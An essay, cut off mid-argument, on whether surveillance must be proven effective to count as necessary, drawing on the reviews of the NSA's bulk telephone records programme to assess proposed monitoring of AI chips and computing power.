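# Demonstrated effectiveness as a condition of necessity, from NSA telephone records to the monitoring of AI computing power

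## What effectiveness has to do with necessity, and what compute monitoring is

Compute monitoring is any duty or device that gives a government or a company information about where AI chips are, who uses them or what kind of work the chips do. Governments have begun to impose such duties. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires chip exporters and foreign data centres to look into who owns or controls their customers. The aim is to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting abroad the computing power that US export controls keep them from buying.

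If a government wants records of everyone who uses AI chips in large numbers, what must it show before it may collect them? The records would describe the business of all these users, most of whom will be acting lawfully.

In much of the world, the law permits an intrusion on privacy only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim. A measure that does not serve its aim cannot be necessary for it, so claiming that a measure is necessary implies that it works, even if nobody has checked. The US National Security Agency, for example, collected telephone records in bulk for years before an official review found in 2014 that the programme had contributed little.

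### Where effectiveness enters the proportionality test

Courts usually examine necessity as one step of a longer test called proportionality, which legal scholars generally trace to a German constitutional judgment of 1958. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, sets out four stages. The policy must pursue a legitimate goal. It must be suitable, meaning that it contributes at least slightly to the goal. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive policy would be equally effective. Finally, judges weigh the burden on the people affected against the gain, and the burden must not be out of proportion. The test does not bind every government in this form, and American courts mostly do not use it by name, but its stages are useful for judging a monitoring scheme.

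The goal of collecting records of chip users might be to keep advanced chips away from a hostile state's weapons programmes, and few people would call that illegitimate. Möller points out that courts look for an interest that could objectively justify the policy, so officials' private motives do not matter here. The effect of the records matters at every later stage, but in different ways. Suitability requires only some contribution to the goal, so records that exposed a single diverted shipment in ten years would pass. If they exposed none and deterred nobody, users would lose privacy for no gain, and on Möller's analysis there would be no conflict of interests for a court to resolve. For necessity, the court must compare the effect of the records with that of a milder measure, such as spot checks on exporters. For the final balance, it must know how large the gain is in order to weigh it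 against the loss of privacy.

The comparison is harder than the formula suggests because a milder alternative usually catches a little less, costs the state more or, as Möller adds, shifts a burden onto someone else. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, argues that a literal reading of "equally effective" could therefore make the test either too strict or too lenient. A judge can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure, so few laws would survive. But hardly any milder measure has exactly the same effect, so a government could also dismiss almost every alternative by pointing to a small shortfall. In practice, judges don't apply the phrase literally. Germany's constitutional court once held that a ban on puffed-rice sweets that buyers might mistake for chocolate was unnecessary because labels would protect buyers equally well, although a ban plainly prevents more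 mistaken purchases.

Bilchitz prefers a standard from the Canadian Supreme Court, under which an alternative counts if it would achieve the goal in a "real and substantial manner". Someone must then decide whether the gain for rights makes up for the loss of effectiveness. This seems the more workable reading for compute monitoring, where no two schemes are likely to catch exactly the same violations. It also means the evidence must show how much more a measure achieves than the alternatives would. If a full register of chip users would find nine out of ten diverted shipments and spot checks would find eight, the argument that the register is necessary depends on the one additional shipment. That difference is the register's counterfactual contribution, meaning what a measure achieved that other available means would not have achieved in time.

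### Could work, does work, and nothing milder would

People who defend a monitoring measure may make any of three claims about its effect, and evidence for one often provides little support for the others.

The most modest claim is that the measure could work, and the support for it comes from engineering. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies these counters as the cheapest starting point for a meter that regulators could read, but also rates this design as the weakest against a determined adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software can access them. This is good evidence that such a meter could work, but very little evidence of how it would perform against an owner with a reason to falsify the count.

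The claim that a measure works is a claim about results, and it needs evidence from actual use or a realistic trial. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *The proportionality principle explained* asks whether the restriction will lead to a reduction in the problem. Showing that a measure is feasible does not answer that question. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties on large AI developers and cloud companies until the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that such reporting is administratively feasible, but concedes that nobody has tested the accuracy or completeness of the reports against people trying to evade them. The reporting office could therefore function while any number of training runs went unreported.

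Saying that monitoring works also requires saying what it is meant to achieve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that a reliable check on whether a developer stayed below some number of operations would not show whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

Necessity depends on the most demanding claim, that the measure achieves what no milder measure would. The measure's own record of success cannot establish this, because the comparison also requires a figure for how much the milder alternative would achieve.

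The standard of proof a court applies is a separate question from the claim that must be proved. Nobody can have full results before a government adopts a measure, so some prediction is unavoidable. Bilchitz warns against judges nominally keeping a strict test but accepting thin evidence that the government has met it. This makes it unclear what the evidence is supposed to prove. It makes sense to settle which claim is at issue before arguing about the standard of proof.

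### Chips, training and thresholds

An AI chip is a processor designed to carry out many multiplications and additions at once. One such chip, the H100, has 80 billion transistors and can perform about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Analysts often express other hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. Each operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job.

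Developers use the chips for two kinds of work. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers, its parameters, on large amounts of data until the model performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A reply of 500 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes around 10^14 FLOP. A hundred billion such replies take 10^25 FLOP, as much as a very large training run. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so an observer can't tell which is going on by counting chips, or even operations.

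A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a duty to report, register or obtain a licence applies. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Other thresholds apply to hardware rather than training runs. A 2024 US proposal, described in Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), used both kinds. Companies would have filed quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on fast-networked clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The export rule of November 2026 has a much lower threshold, about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

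The table below converts these quantities into chip time, on the assumption that the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Computing job | FLOP | Time on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One 500-token reply from a model with 100 billion parameters | 10^14 | 1 chip for a quarter of a second |
| One chip running for a day | 3.5 × 10^19 | 1 chip for 1 day |
| Training run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
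| Training run at the threshold in the 2024 US proposal | 10^26 | 100,000 chips for 29 days |

On the same assumption, 750 H100s would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU threshold.

Regulators have settled on computing power largely for practical reasons, which Ansari summarises from earlier work. Training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can also deny people access to chips, unlike ideas, and the operations used in training can be counted. The count is a proxy for what a model can do, not a measure of danger, and it may become a less reliable proxy.

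### What monitoring records, and what it reveals about lawful users

Location monitoring tracks hardware, in its simplest form through written reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a monthly report on advanced chips going to US-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries must identify the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. Location verification also checks that an exported chip is where its owner declared it to be or where its licence requires it to be. The records cover sellers, buyers and data-centre operators, but contain nothing about the work the chips do. They show how much capacity a lawful buyer is adding, where, and how fast, which a competitor would like to know.

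Identity checks and reporting duties apply to people and companies. The checks are modelled on the "know your customer" rule in banking. A cloud company that rents out chips must establish who the customer is, and Ansari lists beneficial ownership, key personnel and the stated purpose among the things it would record. The files would therefore name individuals and describe ownership structures that a private company may never have published. Reporting duties also cover the work itself. Under the 2024 US proposal, as Sheppard Mullin describe it, officials would have followed up each report with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, even if it had broken no rule. The questions could cover AI work planned for the next six months, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous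 behaviour.

Despite that intrusion, the information comes from the company being monitored. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures for computing power, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

Workload monitoring is the attempt to learn what kind of job the chips are running, and it varies more in intrusiveness than the other two. Billing records are the least intrusive source. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for commercial reasons, and an analyst can often infer from these whether a customer is training a model. A power meter gives a coarser signal. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load that stands out, but climate simulations, molecular dynamics and financial modelling also produce heavy loads, and Ansari notes that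 power readings alone do not separate them from AI training. A scheme aimed at AI training may therefore bring scientists and banks under suspicion.

The more intrusive methods are counters inside the chip and taps on the network cables between chips. A tap copies the data that chips exchange, which an analyst can use to check what a developer has declared about its work. That data could also expose the model, the training data and the code, which may be most of what an AI company owns. Baker and colleagues hold that any acceptable scheme must protect all three, and they warn that unrestrained verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. They would limit oversight to work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

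The options differ in how much they expose, so at the necessity stage a milder one can serve as an alternative to a more intrusive one. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A government that wanted network taps in commercial data centres would have to show what the taps would catch that this count would miss. It might be able to do so, because billing data do not include chips that a developer owns and runs on its own premises, and no single cloud company can see a customer's use of other providers. The count therefore has limited coverage, where coverage is the share of the relevant chips or training runs that a measure can observe.

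Monitoring can lose effectiveness over time in three ways. Smuggling moves chips to places and owners that the records do not show. Distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across several sites linked by ordinary networks, can leave each site looking too small to attract attention. Rising algorithmic efficiency lets developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models its drafters meant to cover.

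## How the telephone records programme was tested and why it ended

Like a register of chip users, the NSA's telephone records programme covered people who were nearly all acting lawfully. It also ran long enough for outsiders with access to classified files to check what it had achieved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that weighs counter-terrorism measures against privacy and civil liberties, published its findings on 23 January 2014 in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215*. No more than three of the Board's five members may belong to the same party. The Board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and it took up the programme only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press in June 2013 and 13 senators asked for an investigation.

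### What the NSA collected and how analysts searched it

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a counter-terrorism investigation. The FBI had to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sat in secret and normally heard only the government's side. In May 2006 the court began ordering certain telephone companies under Section 215 to send the NSA virtually all their call records every day, and it renewed the orders about every 90 days. The NSA had been collecting such records since late 2001 on the president's authority.

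Each record listed the two telephone numbers, the date and time, and the length of a call. The great majority of the calls were between people inside the United States. The records did not include names, the conversation or the location of mobile phones, though the government could find the name behind a number in other ways, such as with a reverse directory. The NSA kept each record for up to five years.

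Each search of the database began with a seed, usually a telephone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation on the court's list. The software then returned the numbers in direct contact with the seed (the first hop), the numbers in contact with those (the second hop), and the numbers in contact with the second hop (the third). In the Board's example, every number has 75 new contacts, so the first hop contains 75 numbers, the second 75², or 5,625, and the third 75³, or about 420,000. A single search would give an analyst the complete calling records of all 5,625 numbers in the second hop.

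The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. In this example, 300 seeds would lead to more than 120 million telephone numbers. The true total was probably smaller because people's contacts overlap, but a few hundred seeds were clearly enough to expose the records of a great many people who were not under suspicion.

From late 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically and put all the results in a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they had no suspicion about the particular number. The court's orders did not require a log of those searches, and the five-year limit on keeping records did not apply to the store.

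These details matter because the Board wanted more evidence of effectiveness for a larger intrusion. It started from the position of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had put the burden on the executive to show that a power "actually materially enhances security". If the effects on privacy had been minor, the Board wrote, the government's evidence might have justified keeping the programme on the chance of a future success. For a database of nearly every American's calls, it required "a strong showing of efficacy". By the same reasoning, a cloud company's count of chip-hours would need less proof of effectiveness than taps on the cables between chips.

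### How the Board set up its test

The Board's members and staff received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department, watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA, and read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports. The Board held two public meetings, in July and November 2013, with officials, former judges, technologists and campaigners. It also gave the intelligence agencies a draft of its effectiveness analysis, without the conclusions, so they could correct factual errors. The Board reported that the agencies had cooperated fully.

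It then treated what the programme could do and what it had done as separate questions. The answer to the first depended on how else investigators could get call records. They could use a subpoena, a court order or a national security letter, which is a demand that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. Each required them to name a telephone number with some connection to an investigation.

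Bulk collection had three advantages over these methods. It was faster, because the NSA already held the records when suspicion arose, whereas a subpoena or letter might take days or longer. It reached further back, because federal rules required companies to keep call records for only 18 months. It was also broader, because the NSA could trace several hops of contacts across many companies at once, while a request to one company normally produced only the direct contacts of one number.

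The Board took the last of these seriously. Suppose that suspect A calls B, who is unknown to the NSA, and that nothing about the calls looks unusual. Investigators would have no reason to request B's records, so they would never learn that B also calls C, another suspect. With the whole database, they would see the connection immediately. The Board accepted that investigators with limited time and staff might never find some important contacts any other way.

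It also noted that the alternatives worked better in practice than their formal procedures suggested. Between 2003 and 2008, employees of some telephone companies worked inside an FBI unit and searched their companies' records on request. At least one company could supply a number's "community of interest", which extended beyond its direct contacts. It was therefore fair to compare the programme with targeted requests at their best, and some of the delay in the ordinary process came from how it was organised.

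For each case the government put forward, the Board asked what the bulk records had contributed and whether investigators could have achieved a similar result with a narrower request. An export-control agency could apply the same test to its own enforcement files by asking, for every diverted shipment, which record exposed the diversion and whether ordinary export paperwork would have done so in time.

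The method has limits. Nobody reran an investigation with subpoenas alone, so each answer was a judgement about what would probably have happened. The method could also have missed small benefits that never became part of a success story. But the agencies chose the cases and had good reason to choose their best ones, so a poor result is stronger evidence against the programme than it would be from a random sample.

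### The twelve success stories

The government had been much more confident in public. In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that two surveillance programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. The figure soon became 54, and people often repeated it as a count of disrupted plots.

The Board describes the list as 54 counter-terrorism events in which either programme had "contributed to a success story". The other programme collected the content of messages to and from foreigners abroad, under a law known as Section 702. Only 12 of the 54 events involved the telephone records, so more than three-quarters of the list was no evidence for bulk collection of American call records. Contributing to a success is also a far weaker claim than preventing an attack.

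The Board sorted the 12 cases by seven kinds of value such a programme might have. One case could count under several kinds, so the numbers add up to more than 12.

| Kind of value | Cases | The Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 | Saved effort, but where there was no threat to the United States |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 | In nearly every case repeated what the FBI had found by other means |
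| Ranking leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably | The suspect was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | No known instance |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | No known instance |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | No known instance |

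Officials had discussed four of the cases in public, so the Board could describe them in some detail. The best known was a plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked him about mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him as he drove to New York. There, an acquaintance whom investigators had questioned told him that they were interested in him, and he abandoned the plan and flew home.

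The bulk telephone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number for Adis Medunjanin, one of Zazi's associates. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his part in the plot, and did not arrest him until January 2010. The Board could find no benefit from the speed of the search, the five years of history or the extra hops.

Two other investigations from 2009 were similar. In one, the NSA's internet surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to a man in Kansas City, and through him to a group with a very early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange. In the other, investigators identified David Coleman Headley without using the telephone records. He had helped to organise the 2008 attacks in Mumbai and was plotting against a Danish newspaper. In both investigations the NSA searched the records afterwards and passed numbers to the FBI, but the FBI had obtained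 the same information independently.

The fourth public case was the programme's best. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a telephone number in Somalia that it associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The call records linked it indirectly to an unknown number in San Diego, which the FBI traced to Basaaly Moalin. The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier but closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case and found that he and three other men were raising money for al-Shabaab. A court convicted all four in 2013 of funding the group, but prosecutors did not accuse them of planning an attack.

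The Board accepted that the NSA's tip had prompted the investigation. It doubted that the NSA had needed everyone's records to produce the tip, because the agency had started from one foreign number and the San Diego number was already linked to open FBI investigations. It conceded that ordinary methods might have been slower or less likely to find the connection.

The Board's reasoning is least secure in the Moalin case. The Board found no sign that speed or the five-year history had mattered to the discovery, but it did not say the same about breadth. A request for one number's direct contacts can miss an indirect link. Moalin may therefore be an example of the advantage the Board described with A, B and C, although the result was a prosecution for fundraising.

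A later ruling makes even this success look smaller. In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *United States v. Moalin* that the bulk collection had violated the surveillance statute and might have been unconstitutional. It upheld the convictions because it concluded from the classified file that the collection had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the classified record did not support it. The finding on taint does not settle whether the programme helped, since a telephone record can start an inquiry without legally tainting the evidence that follows. Still, the ruling cast doubt on officials' account of the case they had used as their main example.

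Of the remaining eight cases, three again involved information that the FBI had found for itself. In the other five, the records helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. The Board saw some value in this, since it lets investigators concentrate on real threats, but questioned whether that benefit could justify collecting everyone's call records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had "not identified a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. It knew of no instance in which the programme had directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. It believed the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect only once in seven years, in the Moalin case.

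The Board found that call records could reveal the most private parts of people's lives, and called it a paradox that they had done so little to expose terrorists. It cited a National Research Council committee, which had concluded in 2008 that automated data analysis worked well against consumer fraud but might never detect terrorist attacks in advance. A detailed record of how companies use their chips could likewise expose a great deal about lawful research without revealing who is breaking the rules.

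Two other reviews reached similar conclusions at about the same time. President Obama's Review Group of five outside experts reported in December 2013 that the telephone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained the information in time with conventional court orders. In January 2014 New America, a Washington think tank, published a study of 225 people whom it linked to terrorism in the United States since 2001. Bulk telephone records had played an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or four people, the same number convicted in the Moalin prosecution. New America used public sources, which could omit a classified contribution. The Board had access to classified files, so the two findings together are stronger evidence than either alone.

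### The case for keeping the programme

Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the programme and wrote separate statements. Both agreed that the government should immediately cut the searches from three hops to two and keep records for three years instead of five.

Brand argued that the Board had used the wrong test, because a programme meant for rare emergencies can be valuable for years before it has a success to show. In Brand's view, the programme's main benefit was that if a large plot came to light, investigators could search several companies' historical records within minutes, find the plotters' contacts and avoid wasting time on false leads.

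A calculation supports her. If the records proved decisive once every ten years on average, at random times, there would be about an even chance of seeing no decisive case in seven years. Seven years without one would therefore not show that the programme was useless.

Her second argument was that if the loss of privacy was small, a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe could outweigh it. The database contained numbers without names, an analyst had to document a suspicion before each initial search, and no one looked at the overwhelming majority of the records. She opposed shutting the programme down before an adequate alternative was in place, and she doubted that leaving the records with telephone companies would be one. The companies had no duty to keep all their records for any set period, and a law forcing them to do so could make the records available for many other purposes.

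She also cited the attacks of 2001. In early 2000 the NSA had listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, without knowing he was calling from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told Congress that the telephone records would have given investigators an opportunity to prevent the attacks. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had served on the Review Group, wrote that the records would likely have prevented them.

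The Board gave two answers to Mueller's and Morell's claims. The first was that the failure was mainly one of sharing information, since the CIA already knew about al-Mihdhar and his US visa but had not told the FBI or put him on a watch list. This answer is weaker than it looks, because one agency's database can be useful when another agency fails. The second was that bulk collection was unnecessary. The NSA knew the safe house's telephone number, so the government could have asked American companies for only the records of calls to and from that number. Mueller and Morell may be right about the information, but their claims do not show that the government needed a database of all calls to get it.

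The Board also pointed out that there had been plots during the seven years. The programme had given no advance notice of the attempts to bomb the New York subway, an airliner at Christmas 2009 and Times Square in 2010. These attempts were few, but they weaken the defence that there had been no plots for the programme to detect.

Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as it then stood, justified the risks to privacy. But she thought the Board listed several kinds of value and in practice gave serious weight only to preventing attacks. Investigators face many possible threats, and a tool that lets them drop a false lead saves time and may spare an innocent person a closer look. A tool that confirms another source's report is also valuable, because it lets officials act with more confidence. She recommended that the intelligence agencies develop measures of each programme's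 value relative to other tools, and assess their programmes periodically.

Her point about confirmation holds only to the extent that the sources are independent. If the FBI and the NSA both got their records of a call from the same telephone company, agreement between those records would prove very little.

Another of Cook's objections is harder to answer. The Board claimed that existing tools could achieve essentially everything the programme was for. Cook asked how much additional intrusion the programme caused if that was true, since people had looked at the information of less than 0.0001 per cent of individuals. The best reply is that the existing tools expose people with some connection to an investigation, whereas the database held everyone's records, which created opportunities for error and misuse. The strength of this reply depends on whether collection harms people whose records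 nobody reads. The majority thought it did, partly because people might avoid calling journalists or campaign groups if they knew that the government kept a record. Cook thought the Board had not properly distinguished collecting information from looking at it. Companies and officials could have the same disagreement about government records of chip use that nobody reads.

Brand ended by proposing formal reviews at regular intervals, approved at the highest levels of government, to check whether new investigative tools had reduced the programme's additional benefit. Her proposal does not depend on who was right about the programme, and it matters for any finding of necessity because a measure that adds something today can become redundant when a less intrusive one improves.

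### How much the finding had to do with the ending

The Board's majority recommended closing the programme on legal grounds as well as on grounds of effectiveness. It concluded that the programme had no valid basis in Section 215. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. If every call record in the country could be "relevant" to an investigation, the word would no longer limit anything. The court's orders also covered records that the companies had not yet created, and sent the records to the NSA although the statute allowed only the FBI to obtain them. Finally, the Board found that a separate privacy law prohibited the companies from handing over the records.

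These legal objections would have applied even if the programme had stopped ten attacks. Brand and Cook considered the government's reading of the statute reasonable, as had more than a dozen surveillance court judges. Both thought the Board should have left the question to the courts.

In December 2013, two federal district judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme. In May 2015, the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorise it. The court based its decision on the meaning of "relevance" and did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

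Section 215 was due to expire at the beginning of June 2015, so Congress had to pass a law to keep the power in any form. On 2 June it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned using the section for bulk collection. The NSA stopped collecting in bulk at the end of November. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later noted that the Act had implemented many of the Board's recommendations.

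The order of events suggests that the Board's finding on effectiveness played a limited role in ending the programme. The programme continued for 22 months after the Board published the finding, and the surveillance court kept renewing its orders. The 2013 leak made the programme a public issue, the Second Circuit undermined its legal basis, and the expiry date forced Congress to vote. All three could have happened even if the programme had been more effective, although Congress might then have responded to the ruling by explicitly authorising bulk collection.

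The finding probably mattered most for that possibility. Three reviews had failed to find an attack that the programme had stopped, so its defenders had little support for claiming that the country would be less safe without it. The comparison with targeted requests also suggested a replacement. If investigators could get nearly everything they needed by asking companies about particular numbers, Congress could close the government's database and still allow the searches.

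Congress did exactly that. The Act created a new power to collect call records for specific targets out to two hops. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes this power in *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support for the law. The Board had recommended that any new programme be much narrower, and that the government demonstrate that the programme's effectiveness would clearly outweigh the intrusion. The Board had also found little benefit from tracing chains of contacts, even with the whole country's records available. Congress's decision to preserve the technique shows how little of this finding it accepted.

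### The test of the successor

The new programme had fewer targets but still produced a very large number of records. According to FCW, a trade publication on government technology, the NSA collected more than 434 million call records from 11 targets in 2018, an average of about 39 million per target. These figures include duplicates.

Errors could spread in the same way. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told FCW that one bad record at the first hop could generate a huge number of bad records at the second, which the NSA then collected unlawfully. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new power since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no authority to receive.

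The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members had all changed by then, examined the programme again in its *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020). According to Setzer's summary of the findings in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (2020), the programme led to only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. The NSA had issued 15 intelligence reports that cited the call records, and the FBI received unique information from two of them. After receiving one, the FBI vetted a person and decided to take no further action. The other gave the FBI new information about a telephone number that US authorities already knew, which led to the investigation.

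*The New York Times* reported that the programme cost $100 million over the four years. That comes to nearly $7 million for each intelligence report and $50 million for each report that contained information new to the FBI.

This test improves on the 2014 review by covering all 15 reports that cited the records, which provides a denominator. The earlier Board had examined 12 successes that the government had selected. But unique information is a weaker measure of counterfactual contribution than the one the Board used in 2014, because information counts as unique if the FBI did not have it, even if a subpoena could have produced it. The two unique reports are therefore an upper limit on what the programme's reports contributed beyond the available alternatives. For every lead, an agency that monitors chips could record, with little extra work, whether the information was new and whether a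 milder method would have produced it in time.

According to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, the programme was active when the Board began its review, but by the end the NSA had announced that it had suspended the programme and decommissioned the equipment that gathered the records. In an August 2019 letter to Congress, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained that the NSA had weighed the programme's relative intelligence value against its costs and the problems with compliance and data accuracy.

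Effectiveness had a clearer role here than in 2015, because the NSA, which used the records, had concluded that they were not worth the trouble. But low value was only one of its reasons for stopping, and no one can say whether it would have stopped if the companies' data had been accurate. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the power permanently, but Congress failed to agree on an extension, and the power expired in March 2020.

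## How much proof of effect the law requires

No court ended either of the NSA's telephone records programmes on the ground that it did not work. Whether a court could have done so depends on how much proof of effect the law requires, and legal authorities disagree about this. Some require only that a measure have a chance of helping, while others require evidence that it does help and that nothing milder would work as well.

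In 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended a demanding standard for keeping disputed powers in the Patriot Act, some of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. The executive would carry the burden of proof for keeping any such power, and officials would have to explain that the power actually and materially improved security and that its use was adequately supervised.

The word "actually" means that showing a power could help is not enough, and the commission's own findings illustrate the difference. On the day of the attacks, an airline screening system flagged more than half of the 19 hijackers, but this led only to a check of their luggage and stopped none of them. A scheme that flagged suspicious orders of AI chips would be just as ineffective if no inspector followed them up.

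The commission was less strict about its own proposals. It urged the government to finish, as quickly as possible, a system for checking foreign visitors' fingerprints and photographs. The first phase covered only visitors with visas. Even after a planned extension to visitors from visa-exempt countries, the system would cover only about 12 per cent of foreigners crossing the border. The commission may have been less strict because new powers, unlike those already in use, have no record for officials to examine. Its standard therefore gives limited guidance on compute monitoring, where most of the proposed measures are new.

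### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can tell whether a measure works. Suppose an export agency checks the location of chips for two years and cannot tell whether fewer have gone missing. If the agency has the burden, it has failed to justify the checks, but they continue if the chips' owners have to prove that they don't work.

International human rights bodies put the burden of justifying surveillance on the state. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, interprets the privacy article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 167 states had ratified by then. The Office regards the mere existence of a mass surveillance programme as an interference with privacy. A government would therefore have to justify a database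 as soon as it began collecting records, even if no official ever read them.

Authorities must show that a restriction has "some chance of achieving" its goal. On its own, this requirement would allow almost any restriction.

But the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights treats "some chance" only as a first condition, much like the suitability stage of the proportionality test. The measure must also be the least intrusive option, and the intrusion must be proportionate to "the actual benefit it yields". The Office adds that finding some needles in a haystack does not justify a programme, because the proper measure is the effect on the haystack compared with the harm threatened. Under this test, a government that defended a register of chip users by listing the smugglers it had caught would also have to count the lawful companies whose business it had recorded.

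The Office did not always apply its standard with much care. It concluded in a single paragraph that requiring telephone and internet companies to keep customers' records appeared neither necessary nor proportionate, and it gave no figures on what such records had achieved.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's higher bar

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and advises them on new laws. Its 2017 checklist for officials who draft those laws, *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right*, sets a much higher standard than "some chance".

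The EDPS distinguishes an appropriate measure from an effective one. A measure is appropriate if it has a logical link to its aim, even if it deals with only part of the problem. It is effective only if it is essential to achieving the aim, so usefulness, convenience and low cost are not enough. Drafters must explain why existing measures and less intrusive alternatives fall short, and why the new measure would do better. They must support all of this with scientifically verifiable facts or statistics.

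The evidence must also concern the problem the measure addresses. In 2011 the EDPS reviewed a proposal to collect airline passengers' records for use against terrorism and serious transnational crime. The supporting documents cited 14,000 criminal offences per 100,000 people in EU countries in 2007. The EDPS rejected the figure because it covered crime of every kind. An export agency would make the same mistake if it justified chip tracking with the number of chips sold in a region instead of the number of buyers who had diverted them.

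Under the EDPS checklist, a milder alternative counts if it is comparably effective, a standard close to the Canadian one that Bilchitz prefers. Several milder measures together can count as one alternative. Drafters may not dismiss an alternative at this stage because it costs more, but they may consider cost later, when they balance the gain against the intrusion. An agency that preferred network taps because inspectors were expensive would therefore have to show that inspections would catch less.

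EDRi (2019), a European network of digital rights groups, argued that a new measure should fail the proportionality test if nobody has systematically assessed the existing ones. This requirement is sensible for compute monitoring, because export paperwork and cloud billing records already exist. An agency that doesn't know what they catch can't estimate how much a new duty would add.

Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, said in his office's 2017 checklist, *Privacy-friendly policymaking made easier*, that policymakers must be able to demonstrate that a limitation is "absolutely necessary". The checklist is advisory, and legislators make the final decision. It applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable human being. That would include the names of a cloud customer's owners and key staff, but usually not a count of the chips in a company's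 data centre.

### What the EU's highest court accepted about evasion

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Justice reviewed a 2006 directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they had said. A campaign group challenged the directive in Ireland, and a regional government and more than 11,000 people did so in Austria.

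Two of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government pointed out that people could avoid the directive by using means of communication that fell outside its scope or let them remain anonymous. If serious criminals were the most likely to use these, the records would mostly be about other people.

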